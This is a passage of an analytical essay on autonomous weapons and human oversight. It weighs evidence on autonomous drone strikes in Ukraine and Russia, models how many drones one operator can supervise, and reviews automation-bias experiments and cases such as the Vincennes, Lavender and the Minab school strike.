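Kokhanovskyy's word is the main public evidence for all of this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Ukrainian military officials didn't answer New Scientist's questions. Reports also differ on his role. Niles describes the drones as his company's, while PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that he said his present company was not involved but that he has first-hand knowledge of the project. He also stands to gain from the publicity. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy and is building a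 battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step.

Even if everything he says is accurate, artillery or another drone could have killed the two men, unless somebody had filmed the same ground shortly before the launch. Nobody watched the attacks, and this was one of the most heavily fought-over parts of the front. The autonomous drones probably did kill them, since the necessary software existed in 2024 and the drones had flown there to attack whatever they found. But *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) presents this as settled fact, which is more than the evidence supports. It is also unclear whether the test was the first of its kind, given the disputed Kargu-2 attacks in Libya.

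Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that "everything it sees will be killed." A soldier who was surrendering or badly wounded would have had no protection except the commander's choice of where and when to send the drones.

Accounts of the Ukrainian rule that now forbids such attacks also vary. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, while dev.ua, citing New Scientist's defense industry sources, describes a ban on using AI in that stage against enemy personnel. The second, narrower version is easier to believe because Ukrainian forces openly use terminal guidance, which is AI in the final stage.

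### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The physical evidence about the July 2026 drone attack that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia comes mostly from Ukrainian officials. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, the Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Officials said its computer held the recognition code as well as terrain images it could use to stay on course. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed the modules in the newspaper's photographs were its Jetson Orin.

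It is well established that three people died and that Russia was using drones that had no operator link and carried computers capable of recognizing targets. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The evidence about the drone that killed them is weaker. Officials showed the reporters wreckage from two other drones, and the article has no picture of this one's wreckage. Outsiders have to rely on investigators from one side of the war to know what its computer contained.

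The software's role in the deaths also seems to be smaller than the headlines suggest. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the propane tanks it was meant to find. On this account, the three people died because the drone steered badly, not because software classified them as targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim", which is true, but they also selected the place. A pilot watching video might have seen the people and turned away, or, if determined to attack the station, might have hit the tanks and killed more people.

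Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. The 2026 CSIS paper she co-wrote is less clear about how autonomous Russian drones are. It says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both descriptions could fit the Zaporizhzhia drone. Nobody could stop it after launch, but it chose only among objects at a site that people had picked.

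### Canning's division between weapons and people

In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* that machines should be free to attack weapons, while a person decides on any attack on people. He wanted to gain the benefits of autonomy without letting machines decide to kill. A robot could destroy a missile launcher by itself but would have to ask before firing at the soldiers beside it. It might first use nonlethal means to persuade them to abandon the launcher. Part of Canning's concern was that an army needing an operator for every armed robot can't have many more robots than operators.

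His proposal works well when the target is a weapon with nobody in or near it, such as an incoming missile or an attack drone over open country. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, has presented the Zerov-8, an autonomous interceptor for use against drones. As armies replace crewed weapons with uncrewed ones, more of their targets will be of this kind.

Canning's approach fails when a weapon has a crew. A machine can't destroy an occupied tank without killing the people inside, or a rifle without endangering the person holding it. The truck near Bakhmut may well have had a driver. Such an attack may still be legal, since enemy soldiers are lawful targets, but a machine would then be deciding to kill people, which Canning wanted to avoid.

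Many objects also have both military and civilian uses. Software can easily attack a civilian pickup truck because some pickups carry machine guns. The Zaporizhzhia drone looked for objects, not people, but three people still died. Canning's rule would have excluded a gas station's propane tanks because they are not weapons, but only if the people who trained the software had followed it.

An enemy would adapt as well. If robots could attack vehicles freely but needed permission to attack people, its soldiers would have good reason to leave their vehicles and walk, or to park a rocket launcher among apartment buildings. A safer rule would let machines attack only weapons with nobody in or near them. But a machine would then have to confirm that a vehicle is empty, and it often can't do that with a camera outside the vehicle. In practice, the rule would limit unsupervised attacks mainly to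 targets in the air and uncrewed boats at sea.

### Who gains, and for how long

The weaker side usually has more to gain from cheap machines and automation. CSIS describes removing soldiers from combat as "an existential necessity" for Ukraine, because Russia has many more people to lose. Ukraine has therefore focused on expendable drones, fast training and software that makes up for a shortage of skilled pilots.

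A richer military owns expensive aircraft and bases that cheap drones can destroy, and it may go to great lengths to save a single crew. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of the two people aboard involved 155 aircraft. The United States is buying uncrewed jets partly to keep pilots out of such situations, despite moral objections to putting only one side at risk. It can also keep a person in control of them more easily, since it has satellites, relay aircraft and the means to attack jammers. That advantage would shrink against an opponent such as China, which could attack the satellites and relays.

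Military need doesn't fully explain who gives up human control. Ukraine is short of soldiers and apparently forbids machines to choose people as targets, while Russia has more soldiers and has attacked a city with drones that nobody can recall. Ukraine relies on Western governments for weapons and money, which probably makes it more careful about its reputation. Even so, former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine is testing software in Russian-annexed Crimea that selects targets on its own. According to Meduza, no deaths from these attacks have been reported.

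An advantage in hardware doesn't last long. CSIS found that either side can copy a drone's physical design within weeks, but that encrypted software takes considerably longer. Ukrainian experts could read the data on the Zaporizhzhia drone because its developers had left it unprotected. StrategyPage thinks that Ukraine innovates faster and Russia follows a few months or more behind, though Russia was first to use fiber-optic drones in large numbers. The software that connects many units takes longest to copy. Ukraine's Delta began as a volunteers' digital map in 2016, and Russia is still building its equivalent, Svod.

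Export controls do little to slow copying when the key part is an ordinary commercial product. Nvidia says it doesn't sell its Jetson Orin module in Russia and can't track every unit that resellers pass on. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The module dated from March 2025, long after the West introduced broad restrictions.

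If removing human approval gives one side an advantage, the other side can remove it too, perhaps within months, and then neither has the advantage and both have less control. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako warns that the first state to make fully autonomous strikes normal would pressure others to follow. That seems right, although the Russian and Ukrainian tests don't prove it, because each country might have run them anyway. An army can also respond to an autonomous drone with better jamming-resistant links, cheaper interceptors or terminal guidance, none of which requires it to stop approving targets.

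### A command for winning the cost exchange

The United States now plans a military command around these ideas. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a November 30 memo. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to begin initial operations by October 1. A new unified combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass any.

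The approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and deliver lasting combat power "while winning the cost exchange." Hegseth named the command's setup project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers defeated a larger French army in 1415. The comparison fits in that longbows were inexpensive, but it fits less well for their users, because archers took years to train and were scarce, much as drone crews are now.

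The goal makes sense for a military that has been firing million-dollar missiles at $35,000 drones. Measuring success by the cost exchange, though, takes account of a destroyed truck but not a passer-by killed beside it. It could also lead planners to see operators mainly as an expense. The mission statement doesn't mention human judgment, but the command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09 and the laws of war.

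The cost exchange by itself gives only a weak reason to remove human approval. At the midpoint hit rates from Ukraine, terminal guidance, which still lets a person choose the target, cuts the drones needed per hit from about 6.7 to 1.3. Full autonomy could cut the number only to 1, even if it never missed. Five minutes of an operator's time at $60 an hour costs $5, or 1 percent of the price of a $500 drone. The case for removing approval is strongest where jamming stops the drone before it can lock on to a target, or where defenders have only seconds to fire.

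## How many machines can one person supervise?

A person can solve only one complicated problem at a time, which limits how many machines they can supervise. The number one operator can supervise at an acceptable standard is called the fan-out. For a long time it was one or less. The Predator and Shadow, two American drones, each needed a crew of two, and in 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, still described at least one operator per aircraft as normal. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI software for engineering and drone operations, contrasts this with DARPA's CODE program, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. During some CODE trials communications were offline and the aircraft must have relied on earlier instructions, so "supervised" overstates the commander's role during those periods.

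### The fan-out formula

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to help four others, so one person can handle five. If N is the time a machine can be left alone and I is the time it then needs from the operator,

fan-out = N/I + 1.

Robotics researchers first used this formula for ground robots. It assumes that the machines are identical, that they need help one at a time in a fixed order, and that the operator never pauses. With five drones, the operator in this example is busy for the whole of every 75-second cycle. Earlier studies had found that people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. To stay within that limit, the operator could supervise only three drones.

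Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time W that a machine spends needing help but not getting it:

fan-out = N/(I + W) + 1.

If each drone waits 10 seconds, the result is 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, or three whole drones. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. The waiting time, W, tends to grow as the operator takes on more drones, so a value measured with four would probably be too low for twelve. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

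In one test, 12 people each supervised four simulated armed drones attacking air defenses in two half-hour sessions. Three people used each of four versions of the planning software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including the measured waiting times lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36 percent for the most automated version and by up to 67 percent for the others.

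Operators' failure to notice a problem caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. One version of the software warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. With only three people per version, the ranking of the four versions is unreliable, but the study does show that a feature meant to save operators' attention can take it up instead.

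### Early simulator studies

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the largest number of vehicles that one person handled effectively in earlier simulations. In all of those simulations, software kept the aircraft stable in flight.

| What the person did | Most vehicles |
|---|---|
| Navigated a drone and ran its sensors without further help | 1 |
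| Did the same with a navigation autopilot or audible alerts | 2 |
| Approved or vetoed solutions that software proposed | 4 |
| Accepted, rejected or replaced plans for armed drones | 4 |
| Managed armed drones attacking air defenses | 5 |
| Set goals for munitions that searched an area and shared out the work themselves | 8 |
| Managed the missions of Tomahawk cruise missiles that flew themselves | 12 |

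The number rises as software takes over more of the work, but the figures are not directly comparable. The studies mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, and the vehicles within each study were identical. The two highest figures are for fast weapons on one-way flights, which leave little time to intervene. An operator can "handle" twelve missiles partly because there isn't much to do for each. When the researchers penalized missed targets and delays, they predicted that one person would do best with two to four armed drones and significantly worse with more than about five.

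### Steering a swarm and approving its shots

Steering a swarm doesn't have to take longer as the swarm grows, because one instruction can cover every machine. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an interface on which the user draws where a group of rovers should spread out. The rovers then move to match the drawing, which takes about as long to make for a hundred rovers as for ten.

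Approving attacks is different because each target raises new questions. Suppose 40 drones each propose one target every ten minutes, which makes four proposals a minute. If a careful review takes 45 seconds, each minute brings 180 seconds of work, enough to occupy three people full time. To keep each reviewer at 70 percent load,

reviewers = (4 × 45 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.7 = 4.3,

so the unit needs five. Doubling the number of drones would double the work, even if one person could still steer them all.

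A single reviewer working without a break would finish about 13 of the 40 proposals in ten minutes. The last of the remaining 27 would wait another 20 minutes, and by then the target may have moved or the drone may need a new battery. To keep up, the reviewer would have to spend no more than 15 seconds on each target.

A veto rule would remove the delay, but one person could still properly review only a third of the targets, and the drones would attack the rest without a finished review. The 30-second veto window in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator would be too short for even one 45-second review.

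These numbers depend heavily on how long each review takes. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and raises the question of when human validation of so many becomes a fiction. Reviewing them all at 45 seconds each would take 150 hours. Six analysts working 40-hour weeks at 70 percent load could do that, which is a small number for a whole army. At ten minutes each, the job would need 72 analysts. These averages also understate the peak workload, because targets tend to appear together during an assault, when the people checking them are busiest.

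### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a very large number of machines comes from OFFSET, a DARPA program that tested swarms in mock towns at US Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" and describe one team's work at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

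The commander wore a virtual reality headset that displayed a model of the town with the robots in it. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan for the swarm, and the commander launched the plan in stages. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as inspecting the outside of a building, and let software choose the vehicles and plan their routes. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

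Two people took turns as commander. The researchers estimated their workload every five seconds over 12 shifts, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were above the overload threshold. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

Some periods were harder than the average suggests. On the day important visitors came, the team tried to launch everything at once, and 16 percent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest overload came a day later, while the commander was struggling with a faulty network and the team was restarting the system with simulated vehicles. Breakdowns seem to have mattered at least as much as the size of the swarm. One commander felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. He said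 "We were flying blind" about another point, when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

The figure of a hundred robots also needs qualification. On the visitors' day, one commander sent out 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, but the 103 were not all active at once and up to 30 of them were simulated. For the team's largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, the two commanders shared the work. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. Its commander set the objectives, and a separate operator turned them into instructions for the swarm.

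The workload figures are also less reliable than one might expect from so many estimates. Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single drone, which is a serious gap because watching a swarm is mainly visual work. Stress probably inflated some of the estimates, though, by raising the commanders' heart rates, and the commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the software did.

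OFFSET did not test the approval of lethal force. Its enemies and civilians were printed tags that the robots' cameras could read easily, and a robot "neutralized" an enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with it. Nobody had to judge whether a person was a fighter or trying to surrender. In earlier exercises the team had tried live video and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the links unreliable. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's workload. A person approving real attacks would probably need those feeds, so the exercise provides good evidence about steering but almost none about how many attacks one person can review.

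Simulator experiments have come closer to testing how people approve attacks. Cummings and Mitchell's participants fired simulated weapons or could veto the firing, but the drones took off with their targets already assigned. The participants' main job was to get each drone to the right place at the right time. In one of the studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, operators had to accept or reject proposed attacks, and some began accepting them automatically. None of these experiments involved real lethal force.

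### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its color. Adding or removing a few drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but when the swarm grew by eight or more, accuracy fell compared with clips in which the size hadn't changed. Small reductions eased people's workload, but people still tended to rate it at least as high as when the swarm had already been at the smaller size, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over.

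This matters if one operator suddenly has to take over another's drones. The task was artificial, though, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring. They expect real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems, which the study didn't test.

Better software may help one person supervise more machines, but an operator's feeling of control is weak evidence that it does. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators searched for targets with and without an AI adviser that suggested what to do next. On average, they believed they could manage 7.54 drones with the adviser and 6.83 without it. The difference was statistically significant but less than one drone, and it measures their confidence, not how many drones they could actually manage. The adviser also gave them extra tasks.

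*FleetScape* (2026) attributes part of the problem to control screens that split information among maps, camera feeds and panels of flight data. The operator must combine these mentally and keep switching between individual drones and the whole mission. A clearer display could therefore reduce both I and W in the fan-out formula without making the drones more autonomous.

### Evidence from the front in Ukraine

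Ukrainian units have started to assign several drones to one operator. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly to a chosen area without satellite navigation. Software plans the routes and prevents collisions. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

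This arrangement suits the fan-out formula well. If each drone flew alone for 17 minutes and then needed 3 minutes of manual control, one person could handle 17/3 + 1 = 6.7, or six drones. Because the drones take off in turn, they should also arrive in turn, which minimizes waiting. According to the ministry, the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system. Extra drones or better weather could explain some of the increase, and the ministry doesn't give the number of drones per operator.

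Armed drone units are also starting to give one pilot several aircraft. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has put all five bombers in a raid under one pilot to save manpower. The simulator studies predicted that performance would start to suffer at about that number. The arrangement may work well if the bombers arrive one at a time at fixed targets that someone has already checked, but if all five found new targets at once, four would have to wait for the pilot.

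Cutting the number of pilots reduces the total crew by a smaller proportion, since only part of a drone's crew flies it. Suppose five bombers each had a crew of four, including one pilot. Putting all five under one pilot would cut the total from 20 people to 16, because someone would still have to prepare the aircraft and load the bombs.

There is much less evidence about fatigue. Poltava's regional recruitment office says that group control puts less load on operators, but it gives no measurements and has an obvious interest in making the job sound easier. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may approve whatever the software suggests, but it doesn't measure their exhaustion either. It does report that one Ukrainian brigade said it lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, and that front-line units are at 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength. The remaining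 operators presumably work longer shifts alongside less experienced replacements.

OFFSET gives some idea of how quickly this work tires people. Its teams spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week. On two successive days, one commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 on a 100-point scale during a two-hour shift, even though he was not under fire and could rest afterward. A fan-out measured over half an hour in a quiet room is therefore probably too high for a night at the front.

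### Ways to lighten the load

*Grouping targets* is probably the easiest improvement. Several drones may report the same tank, and software can merge their reports into one. If half the four proposals a minute were duplicates, the unit in the earlier example would need three reviewers instead of five. Approving several different targets together is riskier. Making one decision about a convoy of ten vehicles saves a lot of time, but the reviewer still has to look at all ten because one could be an ambulance.

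*Alerts by priority* put the most urgent proposals first. The Cipher Brief recommends limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given period, and having the software show its reasons and its confidence in each target. This should help people use their time better, but at 70 percent load and 45 seconds a review, one person can still check only 56 of the 240 proposals that arrive in an hour. The software's ranking would then determine which 184 go unreviewed. That is acceptable if an unreviewed proposal expires without an attack, though a badly ranked threat could go unnoticed.

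*Sharing work among operators* helps most when each person's job is clear. When the two OFFSET commanders divided the town between them, the researchers measured the workload of one. He never reached overload and said that sharing had made his job easier. The other felt busier because he had to explain his actions and work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary. For approvals, a shared queue avoids some of this because whoever is free can take the next target. The 40 drones in the example could then have one commander to steer them and five reviewers. That is fewer than seven drones per person, compared with the hundred that OFFSET suggests.

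*Slowing the machines* gives reviewers more time without adding people. One reviewer could handle all 40 drones at 70 percent load if each drone proposed a target no more than about once every 43 minutes. At the original pace, the reviewer could handle nine drones. Commanders could also stagger the launches, as the Ukrainian cargo crews do, or have drones circle until a reviewer is free. The small OFFSET drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so circling would use up much of their battery. A drone that circles near the front may also be shot down.

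A defender can't slow down the attacker's drones. For this reason, according to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor doesn't need a person to approve each interception. Removing human approval is easier to justify here than in attacks on ground targets, where a unit short of reviewers can usually launch fewer drones.

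## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

A unit with enough reviewers can still approve bad attacks, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission), for example by approving an attack on a tractor that software has labeled a tank, or to fail to act because the software gave no warning (an error of omission). *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says automation bias has caused harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

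People who only watch a task lose track of what is happening. A pilot who steers a drone by video has to keep noticing the road, the wind and anyone nearby. A supervisor who watches software fly the same route doesn't need to notice these things until something goes wrong, and then has only a few seconds to work them out from the screen. Attention also fades over time. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half hour.

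Reliable software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen fifty correct proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one for long.

### What a weak review lets through

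Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If the catch rate is the share of wrong targets that a reviewer rejects,

wrong targets approved = targets × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

The table compares two reviewers, each of whom also rejects 5 percent of the 900 sound targets.

| Review | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets approved | Total approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
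| None | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 70 | 855 | 925 | 7.6% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |

Of the 75 targets the weaker reviewer rejects, 45 are sound, so the number of rejections doesn't show how careful the review was. A commander who sees only the approval rates, 92.5 and 86.5 percent, can't tell which reviewer is better or whether the second is just more cautious.

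Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong attacks. Suppose engineers halve the number of wrong targets the software proposes, from 100 to 50 in every 1,000, but a reviewer who used to catch 90 percent of them comes to trust the software and now catches only 30 percent. The reviewer would then approve 35 wrong targets instead of 10. The value of human approval therefore depends mainly on the catch rate, and several experiments give some idea of what that rate might be.

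### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments built around a simulated drone mission. Participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight gray images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

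In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of rounds, but their accuracy was 54 percent after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification 67 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. It made little difference whether the robot seemed human. Participants reversed their identification 65 percent of the time even when the robot was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

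The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military target identification. It was also a memory test, because once the symbol had gone, nothing in the image could show who was right. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and someone that unsure isn't foolish to follow a robot that seems built for the task. It is more worrying that they deferred to the robot so often after it had told them it could be wrong.

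Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) gave people something to check in an earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer.

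Participants switched their answers after 23 percent of the suggestions. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a modest amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are fairly small, though, and switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

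The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues repeated this experiment with future officers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see the relevant parts of the aircraft well enough to check them against a guide. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. For trials with wrong advice only, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

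The cadets were also better at recognizing aircraft. They got 77 percent right in practice, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. The gap in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to it. But Kahn and colleagues accept that the study can't show that military training caused the gap, because people who choose West Point may differ from other students in ways the survey didn't measure.

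Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is probably misleading as evidence of widespread distrust of AI, because it seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and kept it. An AI gave the advice in four of the nine versions of each round, so the cadets should have had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, although random advice should have contradicted the cadets only about half the time.

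Cadets resisted wrong advice far better than Holbrook's participants. Their education may be one reason. Another may be that they could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's answer against. Time doesn't explain the difference, because the cadets had only seconds, while Holbrook's participants could look at the returning image for as long as they liked. Still, the cadets were not experienced operators, their mistakes hurt nobody, and the study tested only errors of commission.

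A machine's advice can also influence decisions that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in a simulated command center with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

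Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. The result is still a warning about proportionality judgments, where reviewers have no agreed answer to check the software against. A confident recommendation in either direction might sway many reviewers.

### The Patriot and the USS Vincennes

Air-defense crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting wrong output and by misreading correct data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both people aboard a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The software had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organization that used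 the automated settings by default.

A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew was allowed to hold fire, but it had little information beyond what was on its screen to help it judge whether it should.

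In 1988, the Aegis combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly recorded that Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that the plane was descending and associated it with a military code. The captain authorized the missile launch, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

The Vincennes crew seem to have misread the computer's data under stress rather than considered and overruled them, so Kahn and colleagues may go too far in saying that the crew rejected a correct identification by the computer. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, accepts that people made errors in both the Patriot and Vincennes cases, but argues that officials and contractors had developed the software in ways that made its users likely to fail. That argument fits the Vincennes fairly well, because the large displays in front of its commanders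 didn't show altitude. The commanders depended on someone reading changing numbers off a smaller screen and reporting them correctly.

In the Vincennes case, a person approved the attack, acting on a mistake that was not in the computer's data. This makes it hard to treat human approval purely as a safeguard. Any assessment of approval has to count such cases along with the machine errors that people catch.

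### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender is an Israeli program that searched intelligence data for people in Gaza who might belong to armed groups. Attacks could follow from its output, though it isn't a weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and that the army knew about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. According to the magazine, officers often spent only about 20 seconds checking a person before authorizing an attack, mostly to make sure the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

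Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews were probably wrong. They rely on a later *Washington Post* investigation and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. No public log of review times exists to settle the question.

If the original account is right, the catch rate must have been very low. Checking that someone is a man can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a civilian man whose name is similar to a militant's. With a 10 percent error rate, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 mistakes, and this check would miss most of them. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem was a policy that accepted too much uncertainty, and a reviewer could have followed the rules carefully and still approved an attack on the wrong person.

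### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the American-Israeli war against Iran, a missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Most reports put the death toll among children at over 100, and some at about 120. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

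The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The commander of American forces in the region testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted in July that the Pentagon had not formally released its findings, and the Pentagon still had not done so by late October, so most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

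The best-supported finding is that the targeting record was out of date. Just Security reports that a preliminary military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and blamed old intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the school a military target because the building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that the school had become separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds. CCTV (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, summarizes American reporting that intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database.

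AI's contribution is much less clear. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or over 340 a day. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that short deadlines and heavy reliance on AI were among the failures, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

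According to CCTV's summary, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound. The West Point experiment could not test this kind of automation bias.

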